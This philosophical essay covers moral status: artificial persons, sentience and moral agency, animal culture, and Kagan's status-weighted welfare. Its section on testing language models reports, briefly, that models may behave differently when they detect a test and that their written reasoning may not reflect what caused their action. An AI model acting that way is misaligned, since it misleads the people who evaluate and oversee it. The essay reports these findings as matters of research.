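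A conception of the good is a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. To have this moral power, a being must be able to form, revise and pursue such a view. One objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a machine that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that an artist who cares about her work and not about her own happiness still has a conception of the good. Rawls would also give her a fair share of rights and income to pursue it, because he didn't think the strength of people's feelings determined the weight of their claims. A machine devoted to scientific research could similarly use computing power and freedom from interference to pursue its research.

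A critic could say that the artist feels something about her work, whereas the machine feels nothing about anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that philosophers worry about goods that people feel nothing about mainly because they don't want experts telling people what is good for them. On their view, it would be presumptuous in the same way to tell a machine that its chosen ends can't be good for it. This argument works only if the machine has some authority about its own good. We don't think it presumptuous to ignore a satnav when it picks the motorway, because we doubt that it prefers any route.

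If persons also had to be sentient, a small change could make a very large difference to a being's status. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine a machine that has both moral powers and then, after an upgrade, becomes about as sentient as a shrimp. It would go from having the status of a chair to being an equal citizen, which they find absurd. But a small change often completes a set of conditions, as when a signature turns a draft into a contract. They would reply that a signature shows agreement, which is the point of a contract, whereas slight sentience contributes nothing to fair cooperation. This reply is persuasive if a person is essentially someone we can cooperate with on fair terms, but someone who thinks there is more to being a person won't accept it.

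They consider four ways to respond to the possibility of artificial persons:

- **Revise** Rawls's conception by adding a requirement of sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that people disagree deeply about what sentience is and who has it. A requirement of human-like feeling could also lower the status of people whose feelings are unusually faint.
- **Reject** Rawls's conception and adopt one that takes sides on questions about the mind. Lazar briefly defended this option in 2023, but they now think it gives up on finding terms that all reasonable citizens could accept.
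- **Extend** to artificial persons much the same rights and duties that humans have.
- **Rethink** what persons owe one another when some of them are human and others are artificial. They tentatively prefer this option.

It is hard to extend human rights to machines unchanged, because a machine could copy itself, merge with its copies or restore an earlier version of itself. If it copied itself ten thousand times the night before an election, it is unclear how many votes it should have. These abilities also make it unclear how to hold a machine responsible. If a machine makes a promise and then copies itself, we need to know which copies have to keep the promise. We also need to know whether we can still blame a machine that breaks its word and then goes back to a version saved before it did so.

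Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any present system is a person. The moral powers belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life, and a language model that runs for a few minutes hardly has a life. They doubt that the software now built around such models makes up for this, and they call it "presently fanciful" to suppose that today's systems could pursue a conception of the good as a human does over a lifetime. They also think these systems behave too inconsistently to have a sense of justice. They think the moral powers are unlikely to appear by accident in future systems, so developers would probably have to build them in.

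### Whether a moral agent has to feel

In a 2021 article about what she called moral zombies, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms can't be moral agents because they aren't sentient. On her view, we can't understand what it means to hurt someone unless we know from experience what pain is. An algorithm's values could only be items on a list, with numbers to show how important they are. She concluded that a being that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

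Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can presumably still understand why it is wrong to break someone's arm. But they have felt fear, grief or loneliness, and can reason from those feelings. So a moral agent may not need to have had every kind of bad feeling, but it may still need to have had some.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would ask what the machine could do with feelings that it can't do without them. Suppose it notices that a plan will hurt someone, gives this the right weight and drops the plan, even though doing so sets back its own aims. They think a sceptic has to explain what is still missing. Véliz could compare the machine to a colour-blind decorator who matches paints perfectly by reading the codes on the tins but doesn't know what red looks like. If all we want is a well-painted house, this doesn't matter. Similarly, a machine without feelings might be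 an excellent partner in fair cooperation. But many people also want a moral agent to care about those it helps, and it is hard to see how the machine could do that if caring involves feeling.

Reflection might require experience too. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, published by Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen described autonomy as the ability to direct one's life by rational reflection. He suspects that this may require consciousness, because a rational agent's beliefs need justification, which conscious experience may provide. If he is right, a reflective machine would need to have experiences, but they wouldn't have to feel good or bad, so it might still fail Véliz's test.

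Mogensen also considers whether the source of an agent's values affects its autonomy. If someone secretly rewired a man's brain to give him new values, many philosophers would deny that he was autonomous, however carefully he reflected afterwards. Developers give language models their values through training, and Mogensen doesn't know whether this is more like the rewiring or like bringing up a child. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that upbringing also limits which ways of life appeal to a human. They think it is enough that an agent can revise the values it began with.

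### Good answers and steady conduct

Experiments can partly answer whether today's language models have some part of moral agency. Most tests of their moral competence examine how well they reason about a case in writing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite several such tests from 2025 and 2026. MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) tests moral reasoning, including how well models reason within a particular moral theory. Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave a more optimistic assessment of its dataset.

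Another result suggests that the models have trouble noticing moral issues that aren't pointed out to them. Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that raters judged the models' moral reasoning to be at least as good as humans' when it was clear which features of a case mattered morally, but worse when it wasn't. A question about whether a doctor may lie to a patient makes the moral issue obvious, but a long email about hospital schedules might mention only in passing that a patient hasn't agreed to an operation. A good nurse would notice that. Noticing such things is a large part of moral competence, and a test that states the dilemma outright can't measure it.

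Even a model that noticed everything might not act on what it noticed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think there is already strong evidence that language models can analyse moral questions well, and they say the models' moral judgements vary less with the wording of a case than people's typically do. Yet they find the models "deeply inconstant" in action, and they don't think comparisons with human weakness excuse this. Good analysis is only part of what we want from a moral agent, since someone can write an excellent essay on honesty and then cheat on her expenses.

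One reason for caution is that a system's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to its action. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) showing that this reasoning doesn't always cause the action the model chooses. People also invent reasons after the fact. Researchers can sometimes look inside a model for the real cause, and Lindsey and colleagues (2025) distinguished some written reasoning that reflected what the model was doing from some that didn't. In time, such methods might show whether a model helps someone because that person needs help, which no experiment has yet shown for a rat.

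A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A better test of conduct would give it an ordinary job, such as handling a shop's refunds for several months, without telling it that its honesty was being tested. Cheating a customer would occasionally help it meet its targets. In a separate conversation, researchers could ask the model what an honest employee should do, then compare its answer with what it did.

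In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) doubt that behaviour can show whether a system is an agent. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and bad luck can hide an ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses. They propose that a system can't be an agent of any kind unless its own past activity changes how it processes information. A thermostat fails this condition. A language model whose internal settings stay fixed after training might also fail, while one that keeps notes and rewrites its own instructions might pass. Passing wouldn't make a system a moral agent, because the condition is only a necessary one for agency in general.

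### If humans are not the only moral agents

Humans wouldn't be worth less if other beings turned out to be moral agents. If a person's worth comes from her ability to act morally, it doesn't depend on how many others have that ability, just as a doctor doesn't become worse at medicine when another doctor moves to her village. Humans would lose only the distinction of being the only moral agents.

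Humans may well be the only beings with all five components. No experiment described here shows a rodent or a monkey reflecting on its reasons or answering for its conduct, and today's artificial systems seem to lack steady moral conduct. But this could change, because it depends on which beings happen to exist. Someone who ranks humans first because they are moral agents would have to give an artificial moral agent the same rank.

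If animals have only some of the components, we have to decide how much those count toward a being's status. Each component might raise it a little, in which case a rat that cares about its cagemates might outrank a newborn baby, who doesn't yet have any of the five. If instead the components count only when a being has all of them, neither the rat nor the baby would gain anything, and the difference between a typical adult and the rat would depend mainly on reflection and answerability. Those abilities make the adult open to blame, but, like having duties, they don't explain why the adult's pain should matter more than the rat's.

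An artificial moral agent without feelings would be harder to accommodate. Suppose such a machine, with no backup copy, is in a sinking boat with a frightened dog. If humans rank above dogs because they are moral agents, the rescuer should apparently save the machine. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could say that the machine and the dog have different kinds of claim, since Rawls thought we owe animals compassion but not justice. That still doesn't tell the rescuer which to save. Many people would save the dog because only the dog can suffer. They could still believe that moral agency raises a being's status, but only if the being can also feel. They would then need to explain why moral agency makes a human count for more than a dog when it does nothing for the machine's status.

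## Cultural complexity as a ground of value

Another common explanation of human worth appeals to culture. Linville quotes Thomas Huxley, the Victorian biologist who championed Darwin, on why our kinship with animals shouldn't lower our opinion of ourselves. Huxley wrote that because humans can speak, they have slowly built up a store of experience that other animals lose almost entirely when they die. He thought this raised a human "far above the level of his humble fellows". A woman who takes an antibiotic and reads a novel on the train to work depends on thousands of people she will never meet, far more than any fox depends on other foxes.

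People who value humans for their culture may have any of three claims in mind:

- Enrichment: culture gives the individuals in it interests they wouldn't otherwise have, and so more to gain or lose.
- Status: belonging to a culture raises an individual's moral status, so that its interests count for more than the equal interests of an outsider.
- Independent value: a culture is worth something apart from what it does for its members.

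A unitarian can accept the first and the third but not the second. Suppose the last speaker of a language dies in old age, after a happy life among neighbours who speak a different one. The language's disappearance leaves nobody worse off. Someone who still considers it a loss accepts that a culture has independent value, but needn't think the speaker counted for more than her neighbours.

### What Hopster proposes

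*The Speciesism Debate* (Hopster, 2019) begins with Peter Singer's unitarian principle, which applies only where interests are sufficiently alike. Hopster suspects such similarity may be uncommon across species. Human parents usually suffer immensely when a child dies, and humans can also suffer from regret. A green sea turtle lives alone, doesn't look after its young and probably feels neither kind of pain. It is hard to say what it would mean to give equal weight to the parent's suffering and the turtle's.

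Hopster then suggests that culture has made human interests different in kind. Over many generations, people have accumulated knowledge and built schools, hospitals and scientific institutions. He thinks that in most cases, though not all, these have made human lives at least potentially "more interesting, diverse, surprising, rich and worthwhile" than other animals' lives.

He presents this as a proposal that needs two kinds of support. Philosophers would have to explain in detail what makes a life rich, and when two interests count as alike. Researchers would need close knowledge of the lives of the animals in the comparison, which means combining observations of their behaviour with careful conjectures about their experience. The philosophical task is harder than it looks because a rich life can still be a miserable one, a problem that also affects Frey's argument about autonomy. Culture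 brings exams, debt and the fear of embarrassment as well as choirs and detective stories.

If human and animal interests differ in kind, Hopster says, we may often give special consideration to humans without being speciesists in Singer's sense. That seems right, but it doesn't show that we should favour humans. If a charity can pay for either a bereaved father's counselling or an injured turtle's treatment, and their interests are too different for Singer's principle to apply, the principle gives no reason to help either one first. Culture also leaves some interests largely unchanged, since a broken leg probably hurts a person today about as much as it hurt their ancestors before written history.

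Hopster himself says that the status claim doesn't follow from the enrichment claim and needs a further argument. He is more sympathetic to the idea that our achievements make our species worth preserving, perhaps more than other species. Bernard Williams imagined intelligent but disgusting aliens who threaten to exterminate us, and thought we could defend humanity out of loyalty to our own kind. Hopster looks for a reason beyond loyalty. He points out that conservationists already give some populations a protected status, which affects how we may treat the animals in them.

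But a population can deserve protection without its members having high moral status. A ranger may guard the last colony of a rare beetle without thinking that each beetle counts for more than a dog. In an endnote, Hopster allows that if another species could continue our projects as well as we do, we would have no reason to prefer our own species. On this argument, we should preserve humans because they carry on these projects. That supports the independent value of culture, but not a higher moral status for each human.

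### Whether cumulative culture is uniquely human

Many animals also learn from one another. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sweet potatoes in a stream. Within ten years macaques were washing them in the sea, dipping them again between bites. Cumulative culture consists of socially learned practices that later generations improve on, so that they exceed what one individual could invent. Animals may improve on a socially learned practice without exceeding what one of them could invent. As Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, homing pigeons that fly in pairs find better routes sooner if researchers keep replacing one of the birds with a newcomer. However, a single pigeon could in theory have found the best route.

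Bridges and her colleagues wanted to know whether an animal could learn from a companion something it couldn't work out alone. They built a box in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red tab and reach some sugar solution. The bee got no reward for moving the blue tab. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one. With an earlier box that took only one push, 13 bees from two colonies had succeeded in 12 days.

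The researchers then trained some bees as demonstrators. This took about two days per bee, and it worked only because they temporarily put sugar under the blue tab too. They paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although none of them had ever found sugar under the blue tab.

All five had been with demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned anything. Observers often walked close behind their demonstrators, so they may have gone through the movement themselves without having to imitate what they saw. The researchers also can't rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box alone. But one earlier study found that bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so 24 days was a generous test.

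van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a stiff drawer, hold it open and drop the ball in. When the drawer went back, peanuts came out. For three months each group had about 75 balls nearby, and no chimpanzee ever worked the drawer, though both groups once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing it done at least nine times.

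However, the researchers changed the arrangement between the two phases by moving the box to the mesh of the indoor building and having a person supply the peanuts. Neither group was tested with the new arrangement without a trained chimpanzee, so the change itself could have helped the chimpanzees learn. But the order in which they learned fitted the record of who had watched whom, which is good evidence that watching mattered.

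Some researchers think that apes reinvent skills already within their reach rather than copying how to do things. The 14 chimpanzees are evidence against this view, though van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether they copied the actions or only learned which objects to use and where. By contrast, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that chimpanzees who saw demonstrations of how to make and use sharp stone tools didn't pick up the skill. They showed little interest in the materials, perhaps because their keepers already fed them well.

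The bees and the 14 chimpanzees learned techniques that people had devised and taught to the first animal, and neither experiment tested whether later learners would improve on them. The experiments are therefore evidence that other species have an ability that cumulative culture seems to need and that many researchers had thought was unique to humans. To find cumulative culture itself, researchers would have to follow a tradition through several generations of learners and see it grow beyond what any of them could invent.

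In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures, parents' effects on their offspring, and epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes work without changes in the genes' sequence. They concluded that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already questioned whether accumulation sets human culture apart.

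According to Morgan and Feldman, human culture differs in being open-ended, meaning there is no limit to the new forms it can produce. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan says the other systems accumulate changes for a while and then stop. A new leafcutter ant queen, for example, carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to her new colony, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind. But the ants haven't invented new crops and ways of cooking them. Morgan suspects that animals have trouble imagining long sequences of actions or goals within goals. When he makes his sons' breakfast, he has to collect the pans, measure the ingredients, cook them and serve them, and each step contains smaller steps that he must also do in order.

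This is a plausible hypothesis, though no finite record could show that a process will never stop. Someone who had watched our ancestors make much the same handaxes for hundreds of thousands of years might have concluded that their culture had stopped. Open-endedness is also a feature of a whole population over many generations. Most people use words, recipes and tools that others invented and add little that lasts. Their society may be open-ended even if none of them helped make it so, and we would still need a reason to think this affects what we owe to each of them.

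### A girl who grows up without culture

Suppose machines feed a girl and keep her healthy from birth, but nobody ever speaks to her or teaches her anything. According to the enrichment claim, she has fewer interests than her sister, who grew up at home. She can't look forward to a wedding or hope that her team wins. The claim helps explain why keeping her in isolation is a terrible wrong. It also awkwardly implies that she may lose less by dying than her sister would, although someone might still rescue her and give her some of what she has missed.

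The status claim is much weaker. If belonging to a culture raises a person's status, then the girl's broken arm matters less than an equally painful break in her sister's arm. Whoever isolated the girl would also have reduced what everyone else owes her.

A defender could say that status comes from being able to acquire a culture, whether or not one has had the chance. That would protect the girl, but it would make culture unnecessary for status, and it would exclude people whose disabilities prevent them from acquiring much of a culture.

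In *We Are Human Beings, and We Value Human Life*, Burley (2020) finds a similar difficulty in the work of the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock. Glock thinks our duties to humans are of a different order from our duties to animals, because we can share ideas, responsibilities and aspirations with humans. To include people with severe intellectual disabilities, he adds that they can share in simpler human exchanges, such as facial expressions and gestures. Burley asks about people who can neither make nor recognise these, and about people in a coma. He also notes that a dog can tell us a great deal through its posture.

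As a last resort, Glock appeals to the fact that we gave birth to these people and that we value human life. Burley thinks Glock thereby abandons the idea that status depends on mental capacities. Glock also abandons the idea that status depends on taking part in a shared form of life, since his appeal covers people who can't.

### The danger of ranking human societies

If an individual's status rose with the complexity of their culture, and artefacts measured complexity, an accountant in Toronto, who has access to far more artefacts, would outrank a woman who lives with thirty other people and carries everything she owns. Colonial governments often used rankings of this kind to excuse conquest. In a passage that Linville quotes, Singer discusses racists who appeal to differences in intelligence, and he refuses to rest equality on the outcome of a scientific investigation. Likewise, we shouldn't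 have to count a people's inventions before deciding whether their pain matters as much as ours.

Artefacts are also a poor guide to how much culture a person has. The woman may know hundreds of plants, several languages, a complicated system of kinship and stories that take all night to tell. The accountant probably couldn't build his phone or explain how it works. He may not know more than she does, even though the people in his society collectively know far more than the people in hers.

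The status claim would fail even with a better measure of complexity. If an island's last boat-builder dies before teaching anyone his craft, his grandchildren will have a simpler culture than he had, but it would be absurd to conclude that they count for less. Setting a threshold that every human society passes would avoid this result by giving all their members the same status. But Arneson's objection to Rawls's circle applies here too, since it is unclear why culture should matter below the threshold and not above it.

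The enrichment claim can also lead to a ranking of societies. If more culture always gave people more to live for, the accountant would lose more than the woman by dying at the same age. But culture may have diminishing returns. A language, friends to talk to, a craft and some songs probably make an enormous difference to a life, whereas another ten thousand films make very little. A defender of the enrichment claim therefore doesn't have to rank societies by complexity. But if a small amount of culture can provide most of the benefit, it becomes more important to ask what a small amount does for an animal.

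### Whale songs and unread books

Humpback whales have song traditions, and Arizona State University reports that the songs change, spread from group to group and become more complex over time. Bridges and colleagues list the songs among the proposed cases of cumulative culture that nobody has confirmed by experiment, and say it is hard to see how anyone could run such an experiment on wild whales.

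If belonging to a culture raises moral status, a humpback that sings seems to have a higher status for it. We might then have to give his harpoon wound more weight than an equally painful wound in a whale whose species has no traditions. Five of the bumblebees learned a skill from their companions and ten failed to, but nobody would say the five now count for more. A defender of human superiority could reply that only an open-ended culture raises status, which would exclude the bees and probably the whales. But it is hard to see how the number of songs a whale's descendants might one day invent could affect how much his pain matters now.

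The enrichment claim is easier to defend because it leaves the answer to evidence. If a humpback enjoys a new song or wants to learn it, his culture gives him something to lose. But he may also sing without caring about the song. We can't learn which is true from recordings, so here we need the knowledge of animals' lives that Hopster asks for.

If we value human cultures for their own sake, it is hard to dismiss those of whales. Suppose whalers kill so many humpbacks in one area that the survivors join another group and take up its songs. A tradition has ended, much as one does when the last speaker of a language dies. Someone who regrets only the loss of the language has to explain what it had that the songs lacked. Meaning is one possible answer, but people also value music without words.

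Suppose that everyone has died and one sealed library survives, which nobody will ever open. The enrichment and status claims don't apply, because the culture has no members left. But if a culture has independent value, a fire that destroys the library may still be a loss, even though it harms no one. Paul Taylor's question about the traits that people take to show human superiority, "Valuable to whom and for what reason?", is hard to answer for the library.

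We may feel that the fire would be a loss only because we can't help imagining a reader. If an identical building held books of random letters, and nobody would read the books in either building, it isn't obvious why we should want one to survive more than the other. Someone might say that the library has a more valuable structure, but they would then need to explain how to measure a thing's complexity apart from its use.

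The value may instead lie in the living practice rather than the record. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (CRS, 2025) points out that whatever passes from one mind to another must take an external form, such as speech, writing or a demonstration. The library has kept the external form, but no minds remain for it to pass between. If culture is valuable as something people do together, the valuable part ended when the last person died. I think this fits most people's reactions, but it greatly weakens the claim that culture has value beyond what it does for its participants.

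### Machines trained on the human record

Large language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they may contain traces of more human culture than any person could absorb. Whether this gives them any worth depends on whether a model is more like a library, which only stores writing, or more like a reader, who understands it.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They grouped large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, but leaves most of it out. A large model similarly makes an incomplete summary of human texts and images, and can also rearrange them into new forms. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is dealing indirectly with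 thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

On this view, containing a great deal of culture doesn't give a model moral status, any more than it gives status to a library catalogue. Culture doesn't enrich the model's interests either, because the model has none. Its contents might still matter. If a model held the only surviving trace of a dead language, deleting the model might be a loss, as burning a library might be, but it wouldn't wrong the model.

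Farrell and colleagues contrast large models with agents, which can act on a changing world, revise their picture of it on new evidence and set themselves new goals. They say nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from doing this, but in early 2025 all such systems were still very far from human abilities. The comparison with a catalogue fits a model that answers single questions better than it fits one with memory and tools that works on a task for days. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the 2025 article, nevertheless calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

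Others describe AI systems as participants in culture. In 2023 Brinkmann and colleagues proposed the idea of machine culture, in which, as *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises it, machines generate, transmit and select cultural variants. On a music service, for example, one machine may compose a song and another may select which listeners hear it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls AI "an active participant" in culture because it affects which information people notice. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes language models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents in it.

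These views are more compatible than they sound. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026), which describes the same model as both an instrument for studying culture and "a new actor rewriting it". He and his co-authors still classify AI as a cultural and social technology, and they admit that the two descriptions are in mild tension.

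Much of the tension goes away if we distinguish two kinds of participation in culture. A thing can participate by changing what a culture becomes, as the printing press did. The second kind of participation matters to the participant, as singing in a choir matters to the singer. The evidence that machines create and select cultural material concerns only the first kind. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) uses "machine culture" for regular patterns in what models produce and denies that these patterns show humanlike cultural understanding.

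Machines may even be able to have a cumulative culture among themselves. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of language-model agents that produced artefacts, extended one another's artefacts into long lines of development, and formed institutions. This happened only when scarcity and other pressures, limits on the agents' cognition, and shared artefacts reinforced one another. Otherwise, the societies collapsed or stopped building on what they had.

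If belonging to a cumulative culture raised status, the agents in the successful simulations would have a source of status that the isolated girl lacks. We could avoid ranking them above her by saying that culture raises status only in beings that already have interests, but this leaves the same gap as the parallel reply about moral agents without feelings. The enrichment claim avoids this problem because culture can enrich an agent's interests only if the agent has some, and if nothing matters to the simulated agents, they have none.

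The independent value of culture is harder to limit. A simulation that ran for a thousand years might fill a data centre with stories, laws and inventions that no person ever looked at. It would be like the sealed library, but with a growing collection. Someone who thinks the library has value should probably think that the simulation has more, and that there is some reason to keep it running even if nobody benefits.

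Hopster's endnote about another species would then seem to apply to machines too. If artificial systems could continue our science and art as well as we can, the value of those projects would give no reason to prefer our survival to theirs. Most of us would still think it a catastrophe if everyone died and the machines continued the work. To explain why, we would have to appeal to something about the people who died other than the culture they carried.

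## Weighting welfare by moral status

Suppose a person, a dog and a mouse have equally painful toothaches. A unitarian thinks the three pains are equally bad. Shelly Kagan thinks the person's pain matters most because the person has the highest moral status, and he defends this kind of hierarchy in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He still calls the way people treat animals now a moral horror, and he thinks animals count for far more than most of us admit, though less than people do.

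Kagan summarises the book in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, where his basic argument has two premises:

1. The features that make a being count morally come in degrees, and some beings have more of them than others.
2. Unless something prevents it, a being with more of these features counts for more.

A unitarian can accept the first premise and reject the second. Some people hear better than others, but everyone who can hear a fire alarm has the same reason to leave the building. Similarly, minds might differ greatly in what they can do, but any mind that can suffer might count fully. Kagan therefore also relies on judgements about particular cases.

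The features Kagan has in mind are psychological. *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024) explains that for Kagan, a being counts at all if it can feel pleasure and pain, or if it is an agent in the minimal sense that it has preferences about how its life goes. How much it counts depends on how developed its psychological capacities are. Kagan also gives some weight to what a being could become or could have been, so his theory includes modal personism.

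### Multiplying welfare by status

Status can enter the calculation as a multiplier, like the *s* in the earlier formula for choosing between one human and some number of dogs. If *w* is an amount of a being's welfare, the moral value of that welfare is

*V* = *s* × *w*.

Rethink Priorities call the result status-adjusted welfare and describe it as a useful common measure for both unitarians and believers in hierarchy. Kagan doesn't claim to know the right values, so the numbers in this table are invented.

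| | Amount of pain | Status | Weighted pain | How many match one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dog | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Mouse | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 |

If a mouse has one-twentieth of a person's moral status, we should relieve one person's toothache rather than equally bad toothaches in 19 mice, but we should help the mice if there are 21. Unlike Kant's dignity, this kind of status always allows such trade-offs, because enough mice will outweigh a person as long as a mouse's status is above zero.

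The multiplier also lets a person's small pain outweigh an animal's large one. On these numbers, a mouse in agony of 40 units has a weighted pain of 2, so a person's headache of 3 units takes priority. A person also usually loses more by dying than a mouse does. If the person would lose 1,000 units and each mouse 2, a unitarian would save the mice if there were more than 500 of them, while someone who applied the multiplier would do so only if there were more than 10,000.

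Hierarchy can apply to rights as well as welfare. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) gives a version in which we may not inflict *h* units of pain on a victim unless doing so produces at least *m* × *h* units of pleasure, where *m* is proportional to the victim's status. If *m* is 200 for a person and 10 for a mouse, causing a person 10 units of pain would have to produce at least 2,000 units of pleasure, and causing a mouse the same pain would have to produce at least 100.

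Kagan uses the case of a castaway who will starve unless he kills a deer to argue that rights should vary in strength. If the deer had the same right to life as a person, the castaway would apparently have to starve. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, agrees that the castaway may kill the deer.

### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism concerns how welfare is shared out. Egalitarians object to large gaps between those who are well off and those who are badly off. Prioritarians think a benefit does more good the worse off its recipient is. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach a decent level, and others want people to fare as well as they deserve. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, set out Kagan's argument in steps, roughly as follows:

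1. Many animals, even those with fairly good lives, have much lower welfare than people.
2. If animals and people have equal status, and any of these four principles is true, this gap is a serious moral problem.
3. If so, we should spend heavily on improving the lives of small animals.
4. It is absurd to think we should do that.
5. So either unitarianism is false or all four principles are.
6. At least one of the principles is true, so unitarianism is false.

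Kagan's example is that we would have to leave expensive cheeses around for mice. Unitarians can't easily deny that people are much better off than mice, because they use this difference to explain why we should save a drowning person before a drowning mouse.

Brouwer and van der Deijl reject the third step. They imagine having $10 to spend on either a bed net that protects a person from malaria or a piece of expensive cheese for a mouse. The mouse is worse off, but the person may have far more to gain. Suppose, for example, that the person's welfare is 80 and the mouse's is 2, and that a prioritarian divides each gain by the recipient's current welfare. One unit for the mouse then counts as much as 40 for the person. But if the net brings 20 units and the cheese 0.1, the net scores 0.25 and the cheese 0.05.

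They add that people may also be able to suffer more than mice, since people remember past suffering and dread future suffering. A person in great misery could be worse off than any mouse, which would give a prioritarian an extra reason to help them.

This reply works for one mouse, but $10 of cheese could feed several. If it gave ten mice 0.1 units each, it would score 0.5, which is more than the net scores. So whether a unitarian has to put mice first depends on how much good the money would do, and Brouwer and van der Deijl have a better argument on that point. They point out that cheese might disturb the animals' habitat, that we can do little to lengthen a mouse's life, and that mice can't tell us what would help. Well-fed mice also breed, and their young may go hungry. But if someone invented a cheap and safe way to make wild mice happier, a unitarian who gave priority to the worse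 off might have to pay for it before helping people who were already comfortable.

Brouwer and van der Deijl might accept that, since they think we may well have a duty to do much more for animals than we do. They also find it surprising that Kagan objects that unitarianism demands too much, because in *The Limits of Morality* he defended consequentialism against the same objection. There he told readers who fell short of its demands to change their lives rather than deny their failure.

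In correspondence about their essay, Kagan pressed them to explain how egalitarians could use their reply. They answered that someone who values both equality and total welfare could accept more inequality in return for a large enough gain in total welfare. They concede that the reply may not work for sufficientarians, because a mouse's best possible life may fall below the level we would call decent for a person. In that case, helping people already above that level could never take priority over helping mice.

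### Elves and Greenland sharks

Kagan could also give up the claim about spending and keep a claim about fairness. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, quotes him as finding it "impossible to take seriously" the idea that inequality between mice and people is objectionable in itself. On this reading, unitarianism is implausible even if we can do nothing for mice, because it implies that we should regret the inequality.

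Kagan sees no reason why the distribution of welfare should matter for people but not for animals. Multiplying each benefit by the recipient's status isn't enough, however. In the example of the net and the cheese, one unit for the mouse counted 40 times as much as one for the person, so if the mouse's status were 0.05, it would still count twice as much. Kagan instead builds status into the distributive principles themselves. A sufficientarian might say, for example, that a decent life requires a welfare of 50 for a person but only 1 for a mouse. The mouse at 2 then has enough, while a person at 40 doesn't.

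Crummett replies that we can be just as untroubled by a gap between beings of equal status. The elves in fantasy stories have minds much like ours but live many times longer, so on Kagan's view they have about the same status as humans. If great natural inequality between equals were unfair, elves should heavily favour humans to make up for our short lives, but readers of these stories don't seem to think they should.

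Crummett's real example is the Greenland shark, which lives 300 to 500 years, while a mouse lives one or two. He asks us to assume that sharks and mice have similar psychological capacities, since it would be easy to pick another pair of animals if they don't. If a zookeeper could improve either the shark tank or the mouse enclosure, and the sharks would benefit much more, few people would think the zookeeper should choose the mice just because they have shorter lives.

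His explanation is that we tend not to mind inequalities that nobody caused. If we are right not to mind them, a unitarian doesn't have to object to the gap between people and mice, because nobody caused that either. If we are wrong, our lack of concern about mice could be part of the same mistake. In both cases, Kagan no longer has his reason for rejecting unitarianism.

Kagan could answer that humans and elves both live long enough to have decent lives, so neither has a complaint. But elves would think it a tragedy if one of them died at 80. Since Kagan holds that psychological capacities determine what counts as a decent life, he can't accept both their judgement and ours. Crummett suspects that we call a life decent when it is about as long as we expect for the species, which has nothing to do with moral status.

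### Counting the same capacity twice

Most psychological capacities that raise a person's status also increase how much she can gain or lose. Someone who can make plans has more to lose by dying than someone who can't. If the ability to plan also raises her status, it increases both *w* and *s*. Suppose a person has ten times as much of this ability as a dog, and that both the loss from dying and moral status are proportional to it. The person loses ten times as much and each unit of loss counts ten times as much, so her death is a hundred times as bad as the dog's.

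Brouwer and van der Deijl think this double counting is unfair and unnecessary. Kagan wants to avoid the conclusion that we should favour mice, and he could do so by giving more weight to the size of a benefit and less to how badly off its recipient is.

It can be legitimate to use one fact twice. Under a progressive income tax, someone with a higher income pays tax on more money and at a higher rate. But a government has to justify the higher rate separately, perhaps by saying that rich people can spare more. Kagan likewise needs to explain why a person's abilities should give her loss extra weight when we have already counted everything those abilities add to the loss.

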